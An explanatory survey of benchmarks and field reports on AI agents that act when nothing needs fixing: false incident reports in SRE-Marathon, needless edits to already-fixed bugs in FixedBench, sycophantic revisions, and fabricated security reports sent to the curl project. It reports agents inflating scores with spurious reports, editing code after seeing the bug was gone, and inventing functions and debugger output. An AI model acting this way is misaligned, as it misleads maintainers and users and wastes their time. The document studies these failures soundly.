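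For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for an incident report that includes one of the fault's alerts, another third for also naming the exact service and the faulty item (such as a configuration setting), and the last third for repairing the fault in time. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and asks a language model (here Kimi K2.5) for the causes and repairs, scored highest with 41.3 out of 100. A simple program that uses no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

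False incident reports don't lower an agent's score. In a worked example, Tian and colleagues describe an agent that files three incidents, one of which contains only an alert that no fault caused, and the agent loses no points for it. SRE-Marathon therefore doesn't measure specificity either, and it rewards an agent for reporting everything.

ORBIT, an agent built by the same team, uses ordinary code to open an incident for each distinct alert signal before the model considers it. With Kimi K2.5, ORBIT scored 25.6 even though it never changed the system or identified a fault's exact location. With the same model, Claude Code scored 13.4 and Codex scored 8.1.

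Agents also filed more reports as faults accumulated. A ReAct agent's calls to the reporting tool rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per wake-up, while its calls to read data rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. It isn't clear how many of these reports were false, because the agent also uses the reporting tool to update earlier incidents.

The benchmark records some unnecessary actions in its "risk" figure, which is the share of actions that fall outside the part of the system the incident could affect, or that break a safety rule. This figure was 1.4% for Keep-agent, but 46% of the agent's 69 actions touched no service with an active fault. The figures differ because a fault in one service can affect many others, and actions on those services count as risky only if they break a safety rule. Some actions in the 46% may have been reasonable attempts to help a neighbouring service, and others may have come after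 the fault had gone.

The last half hour comes close to a test on a healthy system. No new faults arrive, and the last one is scheduled to be gone within 12 minutes. In the final ten minutes, the agents Keep-agent and RAG still averaged at least one attempt to change the system each time they were activated. They may have been reacting to old alerts or to damage from their own earlier changes. Tian and colleagues keep a full record of each run, so somebody could count the false alarms in this period without repeating the experiment.

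Unneeded actions could harm customers, so the team measured the number of slow or failed requests as a percentage of the number in a run where no agent intervened. A figure above 100% means that customers were worse off with the agent.

| Method (all but the first with Kimi K2.5) | Actions in three runs | Slow or failed requests, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program without a language model | 179 | 111% |
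| Keep-agent | 69 | 92% |
| RAG | 68 | 151% |
| ReAct | 46 | 87% |
| OpsMem | 5 | 124% |
| ORBIT | 0 | 93% |

These figures are weak evidence of harm. ORBIT did nothing to the system, so its 93% must come from differences between runs. OpsMem took five actions in three runs, and unless one of those actions was disastrous, most of its 24-point increase is probably chance too. RAG's 151% is harder to dismiss, but RAG improved on the no-agent result when it used a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

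The number of faults seems to explain much of the failure to repair them. In shorter tests with faults that stayed until the end, the ReAct agent repaired 50% of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. The shorter tests also differed in other ways, including how long the agent had to make each repair.

### Vague reports about healthy networks

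Tseng and colleagues measured specificity much better than any of these cloud tests did, although they used healthy emulated computer networks instead of cloud services. Their results for Claude Code are a warning to anyone who plans to send an agent bare alerts. In every case below, the network was healthy and only the wording of the ticket changed.

| Ticket | Reported a fault, of runs with an answer | Gave no answer |
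|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 11% | 8% |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 7% | 17% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 51% | 43% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 74% | 49% |

Confident false claims from users did the least harm. If a user insists that the router port behind a particular address is failing, the agent can send packets to that address, see that none are lost, and reject the claim. No single test could settle a complaint that says only that "the gateway thing" keeps dropping out. With the vaguest tickets, Claude Code correctly reported a healthy network in only about 13% of all runs.

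SADE, the agent with troubleshooting playbooks, raised the most false alarms on the technical tickets. On the vaguest tickets, however, it did much better than Claude Code, with a false-alarm rate of 34% and no answer in only 8% of runs. It may be using the playbooks to decide what to check when a ticket lacks detail. Tseng and colleagues conclude that all three of their agents lack a criterion for deciding from evidence that no fault exists. For Szandała's shop, the criterion might be that requests succeed, the database copy keeps up, and response times return to normal when the extra customers leave.

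## Bug reports about bugs that are already fixed: FixedBench

An agent can often check for a fault more easily from a bug report than from an alert. If a user reports that an input crashes a program, the agent can run the program on that input. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents make use of this. They applied the official fixes for 200 real bugs, then gave agents the original reports. The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35–65% of cases, depending on the model.

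Outdated reports are common. Several users often report the same bug, and Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all reports. Once a developer fixes the bug, every duplicate still in the queue describes a fault that no longer exists. An agent that responds to one of these with new code gives the developers more to review and maintain, and may break a working program.

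### One task from report to score

The benchmark, FixedBench, draws its bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the old code, the fix that the developers accepted, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. For the calendar program that gave the wrong weekday for 29 February, an invented example, a task would go like this:

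1. The researchers apply the developers' fix to the old code and record it as the latest change in the project's history. The tests now pass.
2. They give an agent the code and the user's original report.
3. The agent can read the files, run the program and look through the history. It could ask the calendar for 29 February 2024, get the correct answer (Thursday) and stop.
4. When the agent finishes, software discards its changes to tests, documentation and comments. If any changed code is left, the agent has failed.

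An agent therefore passes if it adds a test for 29 February but fails if it adds a second leap-year check as a precaution, even if the check is harmless. Gloaguen and colleagues don't report how many of the needless edits broke anything.

The researchers tested five models, mostly in the model makers' own coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone most often, but none did so in more than 67% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B did worse.

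The agents relied on easy clues. When the researchers removed the project's history and left the agent to install the software it needed, Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 65.0% to 50.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 60.5% to 52.5%. When they instead added a ready-made test for the fixed bug, the rates rose only to 72.7% and 70.0%, although running the test would have shown that the bug was already fixed.

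### Four prompts

In the basic version, the agent received only the bug report. Gloaguen and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt with two of the models, and abstaining remained correct in every case.

| Prompt | Added instruction | Sonnet 4.6 abstained | GPT-5.4 mini abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
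| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The "reproduce" prompt includes an instruction to check that the bug exists, but it made no difference to Sonnet's results and made GPT-5.4 mini's worse. Only the prompt that allowed the agent to stop improved results. It also helped when the history was missing, raising abstention from 50.0% to 72.9% with Sonnet and from 52.5% to 85.0% with GPT-5.4 mini.

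This check did not measurably reduce the repair rate when the bugs were still in the code. Given the same reports, Sonnet repaired 72.0% of these bugs with the report alone and 72.5% with "abstain or fix". GPT-5.4 mini's repair rate rose from 60.8% to 65.5%.

### Noticing that the bug is gone

An agent may edit working code because it never found out that the bug was gone, or it may find out and edit the code anyway. To tell these cases apart, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the record of Sonnet's actions in each run and label what Sonnet did. On 50 runs that the researchers also labeled, about 80% of GPT-5.4's labels matched theirs, and it found 75% of the labels they had assigned.

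| Sonnet 4.6 | Issue only | Reproduce | Abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the issue before editing | 42.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Noticed that the bug was fixed | 68.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Abstained | 65.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |

With the last two prompts, Sonnet noticed almost equally often that the bug was gone, but the rate at which it abstained from changing the code differed by 15 percentage points. With "reproduce", it noticed in 159 of 200 runs and abstained in 131, so in at least 28 runs it changed the code after recognising that the bug was gone. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing counts as success.

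After the reproduction step, the "reproduce" prompt has instructions to fix the issue and verify that the reproduction now fails, but no instruction for what to do if the bug doesn't appear. An agent that edits the code is therefore doing what it was told. The result shows that Sonnet will often follow an instruction after its own test has shown it to be pointless. That is a serious fault in an unsupervised agent, but the result is weak evidence about what Sonnet does by default.

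The runs with the report alone are better evidence of that, and the usual problem in them was that Sonnet hadn't checked whether the bug still existed. It made needless edits in 70 of these runs and had noticed the fix in only about 18 of those 70. When it correctly abstained, it had checked the project's history in 64% of runs, compared with 31% of the runs with needless edits, and had reproduced the issue before any editing in 49%, compared with 30%. It also added a test more often when it abstained (69% compared with 41%), which Gloaguen and colleagues interpret as a harmless outlet for the urge to act.

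In 87% of the runs with needless edits, Sonnet fixed a problem similar to the reported one. In the calendar example, it might change how the program numbers the weeks. Some of these edits could be improvements the developers had missed, but nobody had asked for them. In 47% of the runs, Sonnet made a change that didn't affect what the code did.

More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate was 61.5% at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at extra high. In the main experiment, also at extra high effort, the model abstained 60.5% of the time, so two runs of the same set-up differed by more than the increase from low to extra high.

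### Bugs that are only partly fixed

Developers sometimes fix a bug badly. To imitate this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt repairs and kept 150 attempts that failed the tests. They applied each one to the code and gave the agent the original bug report. This time the agent should have changed the code.

| Model and prompt | Wrongly abstained | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|
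| Sonnet 4.6, issue only | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue only | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 93.6% | 2.9% |

With the report alone, Sonnet abstained in 65.0% of cases when the bug was fully fixed and 70.7% when it was not. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different bugs, but it suggests that the agents could hardly tell a working fix from a failed one, and that "abstain or fix" made them more likely to abstain in both cases without improving their judgement.

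Reproducing the reported example may not expose a bad fix. A partial repair to the calendar could give the right weekday in 2024 and the wrong one in 2000. Agents are also poor at judging code by reading it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) asked coding agents whether an implementation was correct, and they were right 53% of the time.

The failed attempts lowered repair rates more than the prompt did. Without them, Sonnet repaired 27.3% of the same bugs and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. Switching to "abstain or fix" then reduced repairs by only another 2 or 3 per 100 bugs, a difference that could be chance. The drop was small because most of the edits the prompt prevented would have failed anyway.

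Per 100 fully fixed bugs, the "abstain or fix" prompt prevents 15.5 needless edits with Sonnet and 28 with GPT-5.4 mini. If outdated reports and partly fixed bugs are equally common, Sonnet avoids about 6 needless edits for each repair it loses, and GPT-5.4 mini avoids about 12. Most teams would probably accept that trade-off. A team that closes reports based only on the agent's answer has more reason to be careful, because the prompt also adds 11 to 16 cases per 100 partly fixed bugs in which the agent wrongly says nothing is left to fix.

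Google's abstention policy in *Abstain and Validate* (2025) screens for a different thing, whether the agent is likely to succeed at the repair.

### The same wrong patch five times

Mehta ran a smaller version of the same experiment, with ten fixed bugs and five runs on each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick submitted a change in 60–90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, ending 40% of its runs with an empty patch.

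These rates are higher than FixedBench's, and differences in scoring may explain much of the gap. Mehta counts any submitted change as a failure, while FixedBench ignores new tests. Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69% of the FixedBench runs in which it correctly left the code alone. If those tests stayed in the final patches, Mehta's rule would raise Sonnet 4.6's failure rate from 35% to about 80%.

Most of Mehta's study concerns bugs that do exist. Each model tried to fix 50 of them, with five runs per bug. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of the patches passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its patches failed. Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure, because an operator who sees five completed runs has no sign that anything is wrong. It happened on 33 bugs with Llama 4, 7 with Claude and 4 with Gemini.

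One of these bugs was in Astropy, a library for astronomers. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the library silently converted it to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, which took four lines. In all five runs, Claude misidentified the fault, keeping the conversion and adding a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way.

GPT-5's wrong patches for a bug were no more alike than its patches for that bug in general. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the failed patches scored 0.27 on average and all patches scored 0.29, on what appears to be the same measure. Mehta argues that the models rebuild the same wrong patch each time, since failed patches for one bug resemble each other far more than patches for unrelated bugs do. But patches for unrelated bugs would differ anyway, because the bugs are in different files. Even so, a team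 that runs the agent five times and trusts a consistent answer would have accepted the Astropy warning.

Mehta also tried two prompts on the real bugs. The first made the agent explain the bug and its plan before editing. Claude's repair rate stayed at about 65%, and GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second, tried only with GPT-5, required a failing test before any edit. GPT-5's repair rate barely changed, at 44.0%, while its average run grew from 10.5 steps to 17.2.

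Mehta's result doesn't necessarily conflict with FixedBench, where a prompt helped a great deal, because the two studies measured different things. Mehta's two prompts failed to increase repairs of real bugs, and FixedBench's "abstain or fix" prompt didn't increase Sonnet's repairs either. It increased abstention on bugs that were already fixed. Mehta never tried the two prompts on such bugs. An agent can find out that a bug is gone by following the steps in the report, but to repair one, it also has to understand how the code should behave. In the Astropy case, a test could have confirmed the conversion, and Claude might still have responded with a warning.

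### False premises outside programming

A report of a bug that is already fixed rests on the false premise that the bug still exists. Researchers have studied false premises more widely in questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, for reasons such as a false premise or missing information. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on.

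Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable and still not decline to solve it. This seems similar to what Sonnet did when it noticed that a bug was gone and made edits anyway.

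The harm from reasoning may not be general. The 24% comes from two old models, and *IRB* (2026), a set of automatically generated factual tests, finds reasoning models generally more reliable. A high detection rate can also mislead. In *IRB*, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 appeared good at spotting false premises, but they tended to say that any question had one.

A prompt can cause the same problem. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, told small models (2 to 14 billion parameters) to check a question's premises before answering, and they wrongly challenged 57% of the sound ones. A separate program that read the models' internal activity distinguished false from sound premises moderately well, whereas the models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for this. When Wagner used the program to choose which questions got the instruction, the share of challenges that were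 justified tripled. "Abstain or fix" has a similar weakness on partly fixed bugs, because it makes stopping more likely but doesn't show the agent when to stop.

Some newer models are much better at rejecting false premises in text. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of them and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results. On BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions in technical language that Arena, a site for comparing AI models, describes, Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% and GPT-5.4 rejected 48%. (Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges.)

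Sonnet 4.6 still edited the code for 35% of the already-fixed bugs in FixedBench. A careful reader can reject a nonsense question without looking anything up, because the flaw is in the question itself. The report of a fixed bug is coherent and was once true, so the agent has to examine the code to learn that the bug is gone. Tests of false premises in text therefore probably overstate how well a model will handle an outdated bug report.

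### Results from later models

Newer models still make needless edits. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) studied a related situation in which a simulated user mistakenly complains about code that the agent has just written, without giving an example of a failure. Four Gemini models edited files after 56–80% of such complaints, and the newest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, did so after 58%.

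Few of these edits did the kind of damage Bui looked for. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited files after 80% of the mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement in only 5% of cases. Gemini 4.0 Argon did so in 8%. The main harm from needless edits may therefore be extra review time rather than new bugs, although the samples were small.

Bui reduced the edits by having the agent write a private record before reading the user's reply. The record lists what the agent believes about its code, the evidence for each belief and its confidence. If the user then objects vaguely to something the agent has tested, the agent keeps the code and asks which case failed. If the objection is specific, the agent checks it. Edits after mistaken complaints fell to 23–50%, with Gemini 4.0 Argon at 23%.

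In a separate test with finished reports and calculations, the models spoiled 55% of the correct drafts after a mistaken complaint. This fell to 12% when they wrote the record before reading the complaint, but only to 45% when they wrote it afterwards. An agent with a bug report can't follow the first order exactly, because it has to read the report to know what to test.

Telling an agent to stand firm is a worse remedy than the private record. Gemini 3.5 Flash left its unfinished code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports when it had such instructions, but it attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports when it had the record.

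Agents that maintain documentation face the same choice. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DoGBench*, gave agents changes to software and requests from users, and asked them to update the documentation or abstain. On the 117 cases held back for the main evaluation, 82 needed an update and 35 didn't. These are five of the seven agents, named by model:

| Model | Abstained when no update was needed | Wrote an update when one was needed |
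|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 95.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 93.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7% | 79.3% |

Among these five agents, those that abstained more often also missed more necessary updates, but the size of the tradeoff varied. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly abstained in 7 more cases than GPT-5.5 and missed just one more update. Every agent in this test had the option to abstain, so GPT-5.5's low score also shows that the option is not always enough.

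When a bug is real, agents don't seem especially prone to making unneeded code changes. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took successful patches by 18 models, undid one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. A stricter check found a higher share for the agents than for the developers, so the two are roughly level. The agents' patches were more than twice as long as the developers', mostly because they added tests and documentation.

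Action bias therefore describes these agents best when there is nothing to repair. This does not mean that they add unnecessary code to every repair.

### Does training explain it?

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents learn during training to change code rather than leave it alone. In reinforcement learning, a coding model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each success. Most of these tasks contain a real bug, and an empty patch earns no reward on them. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

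The evidence for this is indirect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the open Tülu 3 models after successive stages of training and found that they abstained less often after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. However, that stage used mathematics and instruction-following tasks, not bug reports. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Mahon, 2026) found that models asked repeatedly to fix programs claimed to find bugs in correct ones, and damaged correct programs more often than they repaired broken ones. Mahon also located a direction in a model's internal activity that controls how readily it edits, which shows that the tendency can be adjusted but not where it came from.

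A learned habit of always editing can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini left 71–77% of the partly fixed bugs alone. The same models also made unnecessary changes to code that was already correct. Training on tasks that always need a change might still have caused both errors, because a model that can assume the code is broken gets no practice at judging whether it is.

A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with tasks that need no change and one without them. None of these studies did that. The closest result comes from Bi, Wang and Ma's investigation cases, where a small Qwen model learned to leave undetermined cases open but at first also left too many of the others open.

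Training a coding agent this way should include partly fixed bugs as well as fully fixed ones. Otherwise the agent could earn its reward by stopping whenever the project's history shows a recent change that mentions the bug, whether or not the change worked.

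## Reports of security flaws that do not exist: the curl project

False reports of security flaws take up the time of maintainers who never asked for them, whereas an agent that edits working code mostly wastes the time of the people who chose to run it. Maintainers can't safely ignore these reports because the next one might be true.

curl is a free tool and programming library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, started it in the 1990s and still leads it. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, puts the number of installed copies at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. Stenberg has blogged about AI-written security reports since January 2024, and the project has published many of the reports it rejected. Most of the available figures are Stenberg's, and they count a flaw as genuine when curl's own security team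 confirms it.

### What a report earns and what it costs

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a real security flaw. In April 2019, curl started one on HackerOne, a company whose website passes such reports to software projects. The bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. By the time it closed, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

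A wrong report earns nothing, but the sender loses only the time spent writing it, and language models have removed most of that work. Suppose one report in 50 earns $500, so that each is worth $10 on average. Someone who spends a working day on each report will soon give up, but someone who spends five minutes on each with a chatbot makes $120 an hour.

False reports take up the security team's time. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the team to acknowledging and investigating each report and explaining any rejection. In July 2025 the team had seven members. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), three or four of them looked at each report, and each spent perhaps half an hour on it, sometimes up to three hours. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

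Even a quick rejection by three people therefore takes about 1.5 person-hours. For every real flaw, the team spends at least 7.5 person-hours on other reports if one report in six is genuine, and at least 28.5 if one in 20 is. Some of this time is useful, because some of the other reports describe ordinary bugs.

A report in good English with a proposed fix takes longer to reject, because someone has to check it against the code. Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* in January 2024 that earlier rubbish had been quick to recognise, like the crudest spam.

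### A length check that the report ignored

In December 2023 a HackerOne user claimed to have found a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections (hackers_, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, 2024). In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The WebSocket code copies a short text into a fixed-size block using `strcpy`, a function that doesn't check the length. The user warned that a text too long for the block could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, and suggested a safer function.

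curl did call `strcpy` there, but earlier lines check the length, so an over-long text never reaches the call. Whoever or whatever wrote the report had recognised a risky function without following the code that leads to it. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* found that the same shortcut causes many of the false alarms from automatic scanners.

Within 19 minutes of acknowledging the report, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked the reporter where and how it would happen. The answers contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. Stenberg couldn't be certain that a model had written the answers, but the reporter was probably passing the maintainers' questions to a chatbot. One reader of his post noticed that a reply began with "Certainly!" and included an offer to elaborate. Another pointed out that the reporter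 could barely write a coherent sentence when asked why they kept addressing the wrong person.

In October 2025 another user, aybanda, reported the same harmless call. Aybanda mentioned the earlier length check but still called the copy unsafe. The user also disclosed the use of AI and stated that manual testing had confirmed every technical detail. Both reports are on a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which Stenberg keeps under the username bagder. "Slop" is a common name for careless machine-made text. The list had 36 entries by November 2025.

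### A function that did not exist

In May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) reported a more elaborate flaw. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and it carries several streams of data over one connection. According to the report, a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two streams depend on each other. It included set-up instructions, a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows where a program crashed.

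The crash supposedly happened in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. According to Brockmeier, curl has no such function, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted he wasted far too much time on the report.

The report labels its crash "expected output", then lists overwritten memory as something analysis had shown. Some of Riddell and colleagues' agents likewise treated assumed tool output as fact.

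In an analysis that abacabadabacaba copied to a discussion forum, Harry Sintonen wrote that the report also included patches for imaginary code. When the maintainers asked about the missing functions, the reporter referred them to older or newer versions of the software, identified by codes that didn't exist either. A text search is enough to show that a function is missing from one version of a program, but maintainers have to search again each time a reporter names another version.

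Attaching a proof of concept doesn't help if nobody has run it against the real program. Another report on Stenberg's list claimed an overflow in how curl reads cookies, but its proof of concept never called curl's code. When a maintainer pointed this out, the reporter agreed and withdrew the claim.

### The bounty ends

The share of genuine reports fell sharply in 2025 and recovered in 2026.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
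|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2024 | 415 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| First weeks of 2026 | 20 | None |
| Spring 2026 | At least double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Reports arrived in 2024 at roughly half the 2025 rate. By May 2026 the project was receiving more than one a day, which Stenberg described as double the 2025 rate. Both figures can be right only if the second half of 2025 was much busier than the first.

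In July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as AI slop and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. The rest included ordinary bugs, honest mistakes, and reports that he suspected, but couldn't prove, were written by AI, so AI can't be shown to account for most of the false reports.

Stenberg announced the first countermeasures in May 2025. Reporters would have to declare any use of AI, and the project would instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. The disclosure rule worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Banned users could open new accounts. Public ridicule helped somewhat, but not enough.

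Some people suggested a small fee for each report, refundable if the report was sound. Stenberg rejected the idea because handling payments from many countries would create work and a fee would put off some people with genuine findings.

In January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours, bringing the total since New Year to 20. None of the seven described a vulnerability, though some described real bugs, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project ended the bounty on 31 January and began taking reports through GitHub. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to submit made-up flaws. He also complained that human reporters were doing worse and that many would rather argue that their finding was serious than help fix it.

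It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty achieved. On 4 February Stenberg said that early data showed little difference. By the end of the month the inflow had "dried out substantially", but the move to GitHub might have contributed. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward, because GitHub had no way to publish rejected reports or label slop. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, noted that no reporter had since questioned the lack of payment. Report numbers then rose again, but most of the new reports were good. Better AI tools arrived at about the same time, so ending the bounty can't explain all of the improvement.

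A bounty alone also doesn't seem to be enough to cause a sharp rise in reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Reports to those projects stayed flat or fell slightly over the four quarters in which curl's rose sharply. Stenberg doesn't know why curl fared worse.

People kept finding real flaws after the bounty ended. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as the bounty had paid for in nearly seven years.

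### AI-assisted reports that were right

As of May 2025, Stenberg had not seen one valid security report made with the help of AI. Within months, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults that AI scanning tools had found. The software developer Simon Willison, posting as simonw, counted 55 closed code changes that appeared to credit the list. By January 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish electronics magazine quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

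The project also worked with the makers of such tools. Over eight to ten months, scans with tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Aisle's engineers checked their tools' findings and wrote several dozen changes to curl themselves. They have found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person in the project's history.

The most serious AI-assisted finding came from Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in open-source software. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could exploit a memory error in curl's uploads to run its own code on the user's machine. Tong's report of 15 September 2026 included a complete environment for reproducing the flaw. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, rated it "high", the second-highest of their four severity levels, and brought the next release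 forward by two weeks. The previous flaw with that rating dated from October 2023.

Other scans by capable models found mostly ordinary bugs. In May 2026 the project received a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company held back from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). After several hours of checking, Stenberg and the rest of the security team accepted one, with low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The scan also listed about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

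In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and reported 22 issues. The project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

### Real bugs with inflated labels

By late 2026, curl rarely received reports of invented flaws. Stenberg says slop has practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI to some extent. The usual mistake now is calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability.

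The clearest example came on 5 November, when OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, with programs to reproduce them. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. In the remaining finding, OSS Scanner mistook curl's correct behaviour for a vulnerability and proposed a fix that would have introduced the flaw it was meant to prevent.

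| Reports | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 415 up to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Earlier in 2026 | About 15% | About 43% | About 40% |
| 45 from OSS Scanner | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is approximate. Its share of vulnerabilities comes from the spring, as summarised in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, and its last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two. If that last figure is roughly right, many reports in 2026 still described no fault in the code. A report can be wrong without being made up, so this doesn't contradict Stenberg. For instance, some reporters had found documented behaviour or unclear instructions.

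Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability is also a matter of judgement. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, recorded that he had confirmed a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then withdrawn it as "just a bug". The project has since raised its requirements for the lowest severity level, partly because AI tools try combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. A stricter standard lowers the confirmed share even if the reports are no worse, so the 11% isn't fully comparable with the earlier figures.

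The maintainers' work did not decrease when the reports became more accurate. Assessing 45 findings at 1.5 person-hours each takes about 68 hours. For a real vulnerability, the team must also write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. In May 2026 Stenberg was spending nearly all day on reports, and his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours.

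The project therefore later tried to limit the volume of reports. In July 2026, it accepted reports only from customers with support contracts. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, which he ignored, and no emergency came up. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. A serious flaw found in early July could have waited a month for a fix, though, and Stenberg could not rule out that attackers had gained from the delay.

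Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read these reports before users have a corrected version. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws, but serious ones stay private.

### The model's error and the submitter's

In the false reports of 2023 to 2025, a tool probably made the first mistake, and a person then passed it on. The tool's mistake and the person's need different remedies. A better model might have followed the WebSocket code back to the length check. The person who sent the HTTP/3 report could have searched curl's code for the function, and the person who sent the cookie report could have checked whether the test program used curl. Neither check requires much knowledge of security.

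Stenberg puts most of the blame on people. AI made it easy to submit a report, and many users believed advertising claims that the tools could find flaws. Events in late 2025 support this view. Careless users were adding to the slop list while Rogers's list was leading to dozens of useful corrections. But Rogers also used specialised scanning tools, so human checking may not be the only reason for the difference.

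The improvement in 2026 probably owes more to better tools than to more careful checking by submitters. The tools now often supply a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report and now takes "a prompt or two", Stenberg says. Some submitters still leave everything to the model, including the writing, and send explanations hundreds of lines long. If they were checking much more carefully, they would probably also have shortened the text. The end of the bounty may have helped by driving away the least careful submitters, but the published figures can't separate this effect from that of better tools.

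A working demonstration shows that curl behaves as the report describes, but not that the behaviour is wrong or that an attacker could use it. Three of the five Mythos findings failed for that reason, and a submitter could have caught them by checking curl's documentation. Judging how serious a bug is takes more knowledge of how people use curl, and Stenberg notes that human reporters have always been bad at it too.

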